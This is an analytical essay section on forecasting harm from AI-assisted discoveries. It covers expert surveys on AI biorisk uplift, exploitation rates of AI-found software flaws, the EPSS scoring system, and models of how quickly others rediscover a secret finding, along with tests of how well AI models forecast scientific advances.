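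Participants in an earlier survey made the opposite error and underestimated how soon AI would improve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how well they troubleshoot experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

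The two surveys suggest that experts expected AI to master the knowledge later than it did and to help novices in a real laboratory more than it did. Asking only for the final risk would not have revealed either error. The risk figures remain untested because epidemics of this kind are too rare to check them against.

After seeing the trial results, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates, and their median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates of the risk if a future trial showed that AI raised completion from 5% to 25%. The median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The forecasters evidently thought that much of what stops an attacker lies outside the laboratory.

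Hong and colleagues could test the forecasts because they counted the people who failed, which is harder to do with criminals. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help a cybercrime group develop and deploy malware, given a 25% chance of success without it. They judged that the models of the time might provide an uplift of 5–10%. Nobody keeps a list of the groups that tried and gave up, so it is hard to see how anyone could check the 25%, let alone the uplift.

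### Severe flaws that few attackers use

Published software flaws at least have a record of use. Each flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue, known as a CVE record, and several organisations note which ones attackers have exploited. A severity rating, whether it comes from the standard scale or from the model that found the flaw, describes what the flaw would let an attacker do, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it.

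Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck, collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. By the middle of 2026, attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with a general rate of 1.4% for the half-year. With only 14 cases, the uncertainty from sampling alone runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The general rate is also calculated differently, by dividing all the flaws that VulnCheck first listed as exploited in those months, including old ones, by the number of new records. Evidence of attacks often surfaces months after a flaw becomes public, as Garrity points out, and the largest AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). The figures therefore support only the limited conclusion that AI-found flaws were not unusually attractive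 to attackers in their first months.

A study of one of those programmes reached a similar result with better comparisons. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave 13 large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, while attackers had no access to it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the firms' published flaws with those of firms outside the programme. Relative to Chinese firms, the participants disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before. Programs that demonstrate how to exploit the flaws increased by about two thirds, but the number of flaws that attackers used within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group. The estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.

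Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws available, so a finding's uplift depends on how far it beats the best flaws they already have. A criminal group with more published flaws than it can use gains little from another of the same quality. A weakness in the cryptography that much of the internet relies on would beat those flaws, and the record of ordinary software bugs is a poor guide to how much it would help.

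If AI were giving attackers much more help, we would also expect a shorter gap between the publication of a flaw and the first attack. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, looked for this in the catalogue of flaws under attack kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Meanwhile, the number of new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

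Other counts give different results. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues' measure would miss part of such a change because it leaves out any flaw that took longer than 90 days to reach the list. They also cite the security firm Mandiant, which found that the average time from repair to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks typically began before a repair existed. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

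In demonstrations, models have written working attacks within hours of a public fix, but the records show no such speed. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have kept up with the larger flow of findings, or attackers may not yet use these tools at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The first would mean that uplift is real but defenders have offset it, and the second that it has hardly begun. The two explanations would lead a forecaster to opposite conclusions about next year, and the records are not yet enough to decide between them.

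### A harm forecast that can be scored

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the best-tested forecast of harm from software flaws. Every day it gives each published flaw a probability that sensors around the world will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The event is precisely defined and the period is short, so anyone can check the forecasts a month later.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe building the third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They gathered 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the product's maker, the words in its description, whether someone had published code to exploit it, and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. They trained a machine-learning model on a year of data to relate these facts to later attacks. They then froze the model, used it to score all 192,000 published flaws as they stood on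 1 December 2022, and waited 30 days to see which were attacked.

EPSS forecasts were much better than severity ratings at picking out which flaws to repair. A defender who had repaired every flaw with a forecast probability of at least 36% would have fixed 3.5% of all flaws and covered 68% of those that attackers then tried to use. Repairing everything rated 7 or higher on the standard ten-point severity scale would have covered 82%, but it would have meant fixing 58% of all flaws. With EPSS, a defender could have reached 82% coverage by fixing 7%.

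Jacobs and colleagues also tested the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers tried almost 8,000 of the flaws that month, about 4%, so forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS scored 0.0162, less than half that. The system has improved since then. On data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above the rest, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, against 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for guessing.

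An EPSS probability does not measure uplift, because it forecasts attacks on a flaw that is already public and gives no forecast for the same flaw kept secret. Of the exploited flaws in the products of Mosk's 13 firms, 57% were already under attack when their records appeared. Such a flaw may deserve a high EPSS score even though the attackers who already had it gained nothing from publication. EPSS also counts failed attempts and attempts against computers without the flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it does not estimate how much damage an attack would do.

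EPSS forecasts can also mislead when the source of findings changes. Mosk found that the extra flaws from Project Glasswing had EPSS scores as high as those of earlier flaws. With many more flaws at the same average probability, attacks should have increased, but they did not. One likely reason is that early scores rest largely on how dangerous a flaw looks. Another is that many older flaws became public because someone had caught an attacker using them, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code has no such history.

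A predictor assessing an unpublished finding also has less to work with, because some of the best evidence EPSS uses appears only after publication. The first version used 16 facts available on the day of disclosure and fitted in a spreadsheet, so its users could score a flaw that nobody had announced. The second and later versions relied on central data and lost this ability. In the December 2022 test, the first version scored 0.30 on the measure that combines coverage with wasted effort, and the third scored 0.78. The first version also used a simpler method and was built to predict a whole year of attacks, which explains part of the gap. But a laboratory that asks its predictor about a secret flaw has no exploit code or public discussion to give it, and should expect accuracy nearer the lower figure until its own record of forecasts and outcomes supports a different estimate.

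## Forecasting rediscovery: how soon others would reach the same finding

Keeping a finding secret denies attackers its uplift only until someone else reaches it. To forecast when that will happen, a predictor needs the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per month that somebody else reaches the finding, given that nobody has yet. The rate is a sum over the kinds of people who are searching:

λ(m) = N₁(m) × p₁(m) + N₂(m) × p₂(m) + …

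In month m, N₁ searchers of one kind are looking, and each has a chance p₁ of finding it that month. N₂ and p₂ describe another kind of searcher, and so on. The chance that the finding is still undiscovered after t months is then:

P(nobody has found it by month t) = exp(−[λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(t)])

If the rate of rediscovery is a steady 0.05 a month, the rates add up to 0.6 over a year. The chance that nobody else has reached the finding by then is exp(−0.6), or about 55%, so the chance of rediscovery within the year is about 45%. This is lower than 60% because somebody may already have found it before the later months, and only the first rediscovery counts.

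The table below applies the formula to a flaw in a widely used program, with invented numbers.

| Kind of searcher | Number looking | Chance that each finds it in a month | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams at rival laboratories with equally strong models | 4 | 0.05% | 0.0020 |
| Human specialists in this kind of software | 100 | 0.002% | 0.0020 |
| People searching with public AI models | 900 | 0.0001% | 0.0009 |
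| All | | | 0.0049 |

A rate of 0.0049 a month gives a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year. The 900 people with public models contribute least to that rate because, in this example, those models almost never find the flaw.

Each searcher's chance of finding a flaw depends on how likely they are to look in the right place and how likely they are to recognise the flaw there. Knowing where to look can be most of the difficulty. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) gives an example from October 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said a researcher had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Lorenc's team found the same bugs that night with a frontier model.

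### Rates from before AI search

Governments faced the rediscovery question long before AI laboratories did, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is one of the few attempts to measure the risk that others will find the same flaw. RAND obtained records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits (working methods of attack) and the flaws behind them from a private research group, which it treated as a stand-in for a state. The researchers then checked which of the flaws had since become public.

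Others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws a year, and a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average between its private discovery and its publication. These figures don't fit a single steady rate, since 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, and an average life of 6.9 years implies about 13.5% a year.

The gap comes from how RAND computed each figure. For the yearly rate, the researchers calculated the share of the group's flaws that others had disclosed by the end of each one-year interval. They then removed those flaws and carried the rest forward along with any new ones. The 5.7% is the median of these shares, so a few years with high shares barely affect it. If the shares in five years were 2%, 4%, 5.7%, 15% and 40%, the median would be 5.7% and the mean 13.3%. The calculation also includes flaws that the group discovered late in an interval, which others had only a few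 months to find.

RAND estimated the average life from a survival curve. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving out these censored outcomes would have made lives look too short. RAND used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the share of still-secret flaws that stay secret through each time step and multiplies those shares together. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve and took the area under it as the average life.

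According to the same curve, a quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53. If the first quarter became public at a steady rate, about 17% of all the flaws would have been public within one year. The same records can thus support a one-year figure from 6% to 17%, depending on the method. A forecaster who uses the 5.7% figure without considering how it was calculated may start too low by a factor of two or three.

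RAND's data also leave out rediscoveries that nobody announced. Ablon pointed out that the researchers compared one private collection with public knowledge, and that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. If a foreign intelligence service found one of the flaws and kept quiet, the researchers still counted it as secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, worked from the records of software makers instead. They looked at serious flaws in four products and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties:

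| Product | Period | Flaws | Reported by a second party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because the project's records can omit rediscoveries. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL's code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only Mehta.

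These shares cover a short period, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once its repair is public, so the counting effectively stops then. More than 60% of the second reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the original. Other parties had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws after one month and 9.5% after three months. For Android, the shares were 13.9% and 20.2%. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87%.

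Much of the difference between the studies reflects who was searching. Browsers and phones attract many bug hunters, whom the makers often pay, and Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever two parties reported the same flaw. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled group had chosen for attacks. A laboratory that keeps a finding to itself is like the group RAND studied, but if the finding concerns a popular product, the people searching are more like those in Herr and colleagues' study.

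The monthly rediscovery rate calculated from the shares in Herr and colleagues falls quickly. For Chrome, it is about 0.07 in the first month and 0.014 a month over the next two. For Android, it falls from 0.15 to 0.04. Part of the fall occurs because counting stops once a flaw is repaired. Another likely cause is that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the easy ones are rediscovered early and the hard ones remain.

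The records of repeated reports support this explanation. If all flaws were equally easy to find, about 6% of the Chrome flaws reported at least twice would have been reported a third time by chance. The actual share was about 20%. For Firefox and Android it was about 30%, compared with the 7% and 12% expected by chance. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports. Slow repairs could explain some of this pattern, because flaws that stay unfixed for longer can be reported more times.

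Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of its most serious flaws, against 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels. A serious, hard-to-find flaw should therefore get a lower rediscovery rate than the average for its product.

### Duplicates in 2026

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually give the maintainer time to repair it before they publish, commonly 90 days. This delay is called an embargo. Lbath and colleagues point out that embargoes are based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is 1.4%.

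In spring 2026, maintainers reported that this presumption was failing. On an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley asked whether to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied for the cryptography team at Red Hat, a Linux company, that separate groups using language models were already reporting the same issues during embargoes. Bagnall (2026), in the same thread, gave the only proportion, saying that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba were reported more than once, while the invalid reports all differed.

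In new documentation, the Linux kernel project asks people to treat AI-assisted findings as public because several researchers tend to reach them at once, "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that someone still has to look for a bug that anyone could find, and that announcing it draws the attention of people who never would have looked. This objection matters for disclosure because a high chance of rediscovery within months does not mean that attackers have the flaw today.

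The PHP case has the clearest dates. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem in 2024. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no concrete way to do so, and work on a fix stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that the same problem let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August.

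Three groups reached within two weeks what specialists had failed to work out in two years. But the number of strong searchers looking at PHP jumped that same summer, because Calif began its audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software.

None of this gives a measured rate. Maintainers seldom count duplicates separately. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counted 15 published flaws since July and 106 closed reports, but the 106 combine duplicates with reports that were invalid or that nobody could reproduce. Samba's "maybe a third" is an impression from one project, and Bagnall did not say how long the typical flaw had been waiting for a repair. Any rate based on it requires an assumption about that period:

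| If a third of flaws have a second finder within | Rate per month | Chance of rediscovery within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.41 | 99% |
| 90 days | 0.137 | 81% |
| 180 days | 0.069 | 56% |
| 365 days | 0.034 | 33% |

The 90-day row is an assumption, though a natural one because it matches the usual embargo. Its rate of 0.137 a month is 28 times the 0.0049 implied by RAND's 5.7% a year. More searchers account for only part of the difference. Lbath and colleagues found that public flaw records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. If 2.6 times as many people were searching with the same skill, RAND's 5.7% would become about 14%. The rest would have to come from each searcher being roughly ten times more likely to find a given flaw, or from differences between Samba's flaws and those in RAND's collection.

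The 81% also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which the Chrome and Android records contradict. If instead 40% of flaws were easy, with a rediscovery rate of 0.6 a month, and the other 60% were hard, with the old rate of 0.0049, about a third would still have a second finder within 90 days. But only 43% would have one within a year, because by then others would have found nearly all the easy flaws and hardly any of the hard ones. A laboratory therefore gains more from knowing which group its finding belongs to than from a better estimate of the average.

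### Why people with the same model find the same flaws

When two people run the same model on the same code, it will often point both to the same functions and the same suspected flaws. They may also use the same published instructions and tools. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, explains duplicates this way in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026): "More than one person run the same tools".

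Another suggestion on the mailing lists was that AI companies train on their users' conversations, so a model could give one person's discovery to someone else. Dahlman (2026) doubted this in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The list's longest embargo is 14 days, far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model. Shared habits more plausibly explain duplicates that arrive on the same day.

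Shared habits break an assumption in the rate formula, which adds up the searchers as if each made an independent attempt. Suppose 1,000 people search a program in the same month, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Suppose instead that they all use one model, which has a 10% chance of being able to find the flaw. If it can, each person has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and otherwise nobody finds it. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 10%. When someone does succeed, about nine others do too in the same month.

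Duplicates among published flaws are weak evidence that others will find any particular secret one, because maintainers get repeated reports of flaws that common tools can find and no reports of those they can't. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that public models can find the flaw, make a separate forecast for each case, and average the two, weighted by that chance, as Scientist AI's inference machine averages over theories. The laboratory has some relevant evidence, such as how much computing its own search took. Dahlman contrasted a flaw that someone found by feeding code to a small model on a desktop computer with one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing. The second flaw's rediscovery rate should be far lower, since only a few organisations would repeat such an expensive search.

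Searchers that use different models overlap less in what they find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Echo used one framework to search three open-source projects with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed repeats and false alarms, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by a single model.

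How strongly this result counts against fast rediscovery depends on how one counts. Echo's 121 issues involve 143 discoveries, since some issues were found by two or three models. Of those discoveries, 43 (30%) were of issues that at least one other model also found. Averaged over the three models, then, a flaw found by one had roughly a 30% chance of being found by at least one of the other two in a single search each, which is close to Samba's third. The sample is small, and Echo didn't test how often two searches with the same model agree, which matters most when thousands of people use that model.

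The 30% also comes from searches of the same code at the same time. In the rate formula, it informs p, the chance that someone who looks will find the flaw, but not how many people look. For an obscure program that nobody else examines, the rediscovery rate could be close to zero even if every model could find the flaw in an afternoon. But GLM-5.3's whole search cost about $22, which is cheap enough that few widely used programs will go unexamined.

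*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from these developments that embargoes now matter much less, because attackers can ask their own models. Valsorda, a former head of the Go programming language's security team, also argues that the scarce skill is now telling real flaws from false alarms, for attackers as much as for defenders. If so, the rediscovery rate should count only searchers who can confirm what their model reports. In Echo's test, only 31 of the 55 issues that models rated high or critical kept a high rating after automated testing, so an attacker who can't test would waste much effort.

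### When the ability spreads

In the table of searchers above, the 900 people with public models contributed 0.0009 to a total rate of 0.0049. If a new public model raised each person's monthly chance from 0.0001% to 0.015%, they would contribute 0.135, and the total would rise to about 0.14. The rate would jump because the release improves the largest group of searchers all at once, even though nobody new has started searching and the specialists and rival laboratories are no better than before.

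For a finding by a restricted model, the date of that jump matters more than the present rate. The most relevant event is usually the release of an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safety filters. Open-weight lag is the delay between the restricted model and an open-weight model that matches it. On 12 security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about 8 months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. They also cite estimates of 4 to 7 months from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI.

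The lag was shorter for GLM 5.3, which came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

Records of models finding flaws in real software show longer delays. Open-weight systems found flaws with most results correct about 10 months after the first system of any kind did, and with an expert's accuracy about 14 months after. Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, since someone may have used a model this way before anyone documented it.

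The table below assumes that the rate stays at the old 0.0049 a month until a comparable open-weight model arrives, then rises to 0.137. The last column gives the month by which the chance of rediscovery reaches 50%.

| Months until the rate jumps | Found by month 3 | Found by month 6 | Found by month 12 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 56% | 81% | month 5 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 25% | 67% | month 9 |
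| 8 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 44% | month 13 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 28% | month 15 |
| Never | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.7% | nearly 12 years |

With a lag of 8 months, a laboratory would have about half a year in which rediscovery is unlikely, and a 44% chance that someone else has the finding by the end of the year. Almost all of that chance arises in the last four months. Using the other of RAND's two figures, the 13.5% a year implied by the average life, would raise the year-end chance only to 48%, while shortening the lag to 4 months would raise it to 67%.

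Uncertainty about the lag before the jump matters most for early deadlines. Suppose the jump is equally likely to come after 4, 8 or 12 months. A forecaster who used only the average lag of 8 months would put the chance of rediscovery by month 6 at 2.9%. Averaging the forecasts for the three possible lags gives 10%, because in one of the three cases the jump comes at month 4. By month 12 the averaged forecast is 39%, slightly below the 44% for the average lag. A laboratory that chose a six-month embargo based on the average lag would underestimate the risk of rediscovery by more than a factor of three.

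The single jump in this calculation could be misleading for several reasons. A laboratory may make its finding with a model it hasn't released, so the wait includes the time before release as well as the lag. Paid models that anyone can sign up for usually arrive sooner than open-weight ones. Lbath and colleagues found that, for every task they studied, public systems reached the standard where most results are correct within 7 months of the first system. However, the companies behind these models can refuse dangerous requests.

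Echo's experiment shows that models with matching benchmark scores may not find the same flaws. GLM-5.3 found some confirmed issues that Mythos 5.1 missed, though Mythos 5.1 found more overall. A forecast should therefore include the possibility that the first comparable model misses the finding and a later one reaches it. A predictor can be asked for rediscovery dates directly, but their reliability depends on how well calibrated language models are at dating future discoveries.

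### Findings outside software

Nearly all the data on rediscovery comes from software flaws, because maintainers receive private reports and can notice when two describe the same flaw. Elsewhere in science, the first publication usually ends the search, so nobody learns how soon a second group would have made the same finding.

Of the other kinds of finding, weaknesses in ciphers look most like software flaws. Anyone can read a published cipher's specification and search for an attack using only a computer, so a better public model could raise the rediscovery rate just as suddenly. But far fewer people can recognise a new mathematical attack, which should keep the rate lower until models can also do the checking. Herr and colleagues called for research on whether rediscovery rates differ for common cryptographic libraries. Their OpenSSL figure of 3.5% can't be used to estimate the rate for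 cipher weaknesses, because most flaws in such a library are programming mistakes. The December 2026 findings can't either, since the two companies may have found different weaknesses.

"Same finding" also needs a more careful definition outside software. Two bug reports usually describe the same fault in the same lines of code, but two attacks on a cipher may rest on different mathematics and still let an attacker read the same messages. For a disclosure decision, the predictor should therefore forecast when someone else will be able to break the cipher with a practical amount of computation. That date will be earlier than the date for rediscovering the exact theorem.

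A mathematical weakness also lasts longer than a bug, because programmers sometimes remove a bug by accident when they rewrite code, while a weakness in a cipher remains as long as the cipher does. Even at 5.7% a year, the chance that someone finds the weakness within 20 years is 69%, which matters for encrypted messages that an adversary has stored.

The software rates are least applicable to findings that depend on laboratory work. Repeating a biological result takes equipment, materials and weeks of skilled work, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices with leading models still failed to complete the core tasks. The people who could rediscover such a finding are therefore mainly in staffed laboratories, whose number doesn't multiply when a new model comes out. The number of searchers could still jump for biology done on a computer, such as predicting which change to a protein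 has a certain effect. A forecaster could apply the software rates to that step and a much lower rate to the bench work that follows, as long as the question specifies which step counts as rediscovery.

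## How well these forecasts can be calibrated

Forecasting when others will reach a finding means forecasting a scientific advance, and researchers can test how well models do that. They take advances that have already happened and put questions about them to models whose training data ended earlier. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did this with 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from prominent AI papers and leaderboards. The test, named CUSP, has 17,429 questions of four types:

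- Will this advance happen by a given month?
- Which of four technical approaches will bring it about?
- How could someone achieve it? (The model proposes a method, and another model grades it.)
- In which month will it become public?

One of the advances, made public in December 2025, was a pair of opioid compounds that strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, whose training data ended in August 2025, predicted that the advance would not happen by December, chose the wrong approach, and put the date at November 2029.

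The table gives the results for advances that became public after each model's training data ended. The date score is 1 for the exact month and falls by about 10% for every month of error, so a forecast that is a year off scores 0.30.

| Model (end of training data) | Right approach (chance: 25%) | Right yes or no (chance: 50%) | Median error in date | Date score | Date score for always guessing the mean date |
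|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January 2025) | 70% | 53% | 13 months late | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 (July 2024) | 59% | 48% | 10 months late | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (June 2024) | 47% | 53% | 12 months late | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2023) | 43% | 45% | 4 months late | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 53% | 52% | 26 months late | 0.18 | 0.58 |

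The models were much better at recognising how an advance would happen than at judging whether or when it would. When they had to propose a method themselves instead of choosing from four options, even GPT-5.4 averaged only 5.0 out of 10, and 3.3 on how closely its proposals matched what the scientists did.

The yes-or-no results look worst, since always answering "no" would have scored 57%, but this is partly because of how the questions were made. To create "no" cases, Wu and colleagues altered real claims, for instance by raising a threshold, until the source no longer supported them. Someone else could still have achieved the altered version, and a model could fail by overlooking a small change in the wording. The models also strongly favored one answer. Llama 3.3 nearly always answered "yes", so it got 93% of the real advances right and 9% of the altered ones. GPT-OSS-20B mostly answered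 "no" and got 18% and 78%.

Wu and colleagues also measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the choice of approach, the average gap was 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.4, which is very good, and 0.32 to 0.39 for the other four models. On yes-or-no questions, it was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every model. GPT-5.4 was 70% confident on average on these questions but right half the time. On dates, the average gap ranged from 0.24 to 0.58, but this is only a rough guide because it compares confidence with the date score, which isn't a frequency.

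### How late the forecasts really were

All six models dated advances too late, and guessing the mean date for every advance was more accurate than any of them. The comparison with the mean is a little unfair, because the mean date is known only in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the eligible advances all fell between September 2025 and March 2026, so a guess in the middle of that window could not be far off. Llama 3.3 probably scored well through similar luck, since many of its predicted dates cluster around the middle of 2025, well inside the test period.

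GPT-5.4's forecasts were late by a median of 6.5 months, but this could arise without any bias because of which advances CUSP includes. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, so those that took longer than anyone expected are missing. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a certain kind of advance an even chance of arriving within 24 months, and forecasts 24 months each time. If the test includes only the advances that arrived in the first seven months, they will have taken a little over three months on average, and the forecasts will look about 20 months late.

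Some evidence suggests that the bias toward late forecasts is real. Wu and colleagues also asked models about events that hadn't happened yet. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted. That is only one question, and AI progress was unusually fast that year. The human experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 made the same kind of mistake. A laboratory should probably expect late forecasts, but it can't work out from CUSP how many months late they will be.

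People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison. Wu and colleagues gave both the same documents about 100 advances, all from before each event. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, against 40%. Their date score was 0.65, against 0.54. So the outcomes were at least partly predictable. But GPT-4o had the oldest training data of the six models, and all 100 advances were in AI. The people also answered after many of the events had occurred, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have vaguely remembered the news. On the full set of AI questions, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 82% of the time without any documents, so the people's lead on that type of question might not hold against a newer model.

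Web search restricted to documents from before GPT-5.4's cutoff raised its date score on later advances only from 0.24 to 0.31. Unrestricted search raised it to 0.75, but mainly because the model could then look up the answer.

For a laboratory considering keeping a finding secret, late forecasts are the dangerous kind, because they make secrecy look safer than it is and give defenders too slow a schedule. Suppose the true median rediscovery time is six months, and the predictor is late by 6.5 months, as GPT-5.4 was in CUSP. It would forecast a median of 12.5 months. Assuming a steady rate of rediscovery, that implies a 28% chance that someone else finds the weakness within six months, when the true chance is 50%. If the predictor were late by 13 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, it would put the chance at 20%.

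Forecasts that put rediscovery too early also cause problems, such as rushed repairs and needless disclosure. The laboratory can see these problems and learn from them, but if it waits too long, it may never find out that an attacker rediscovered the finding in the meantime.

### Other tests of scientific foresight

The newest model in CUSP, GPT-5.4, is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Echo used to search for software flaws, and models have quickly become better at forecasting in general. It is less clear whether newer models can tell which of their scientific forecasts are reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

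The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. When the experts rated a result as hard to predict without doing the experiment, they were right about 5% of the time, and when they rated it as easy, about 80%. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever their confidence. A forecaster that is usually wrong can still be very useful if its confidence shows which forecasts are likely to be right, but a laboratory could not have used the models' confidence to pick out the forecasts worth acting on. Background notes from experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

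Forecasting rediscovery requires predicting what other scientists will work on as well as what their experiments will show. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, gave models the most influential references behind a real AI paper and asked them to write its title and abstract. On a scale from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real paper, GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the references as the answer scored 4.31. The models therefore only partly predicted the specific contribution, even with the references as a strong hint. Someone forecasting the rediscovery of a secret finding doesn't know which papers a rival is reading.

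Ajith and colleagues also tested simple formulas for predicting how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change over a year, which is close to predicting how many people will be searching in a given area. The best formula explained about 17% of the variation. Another ranked the topics' growth fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), but estimating a rediscovery rate requires the sizes of the changes, and the formula got those so wrong that it did worse than predicting the same change for every topic.

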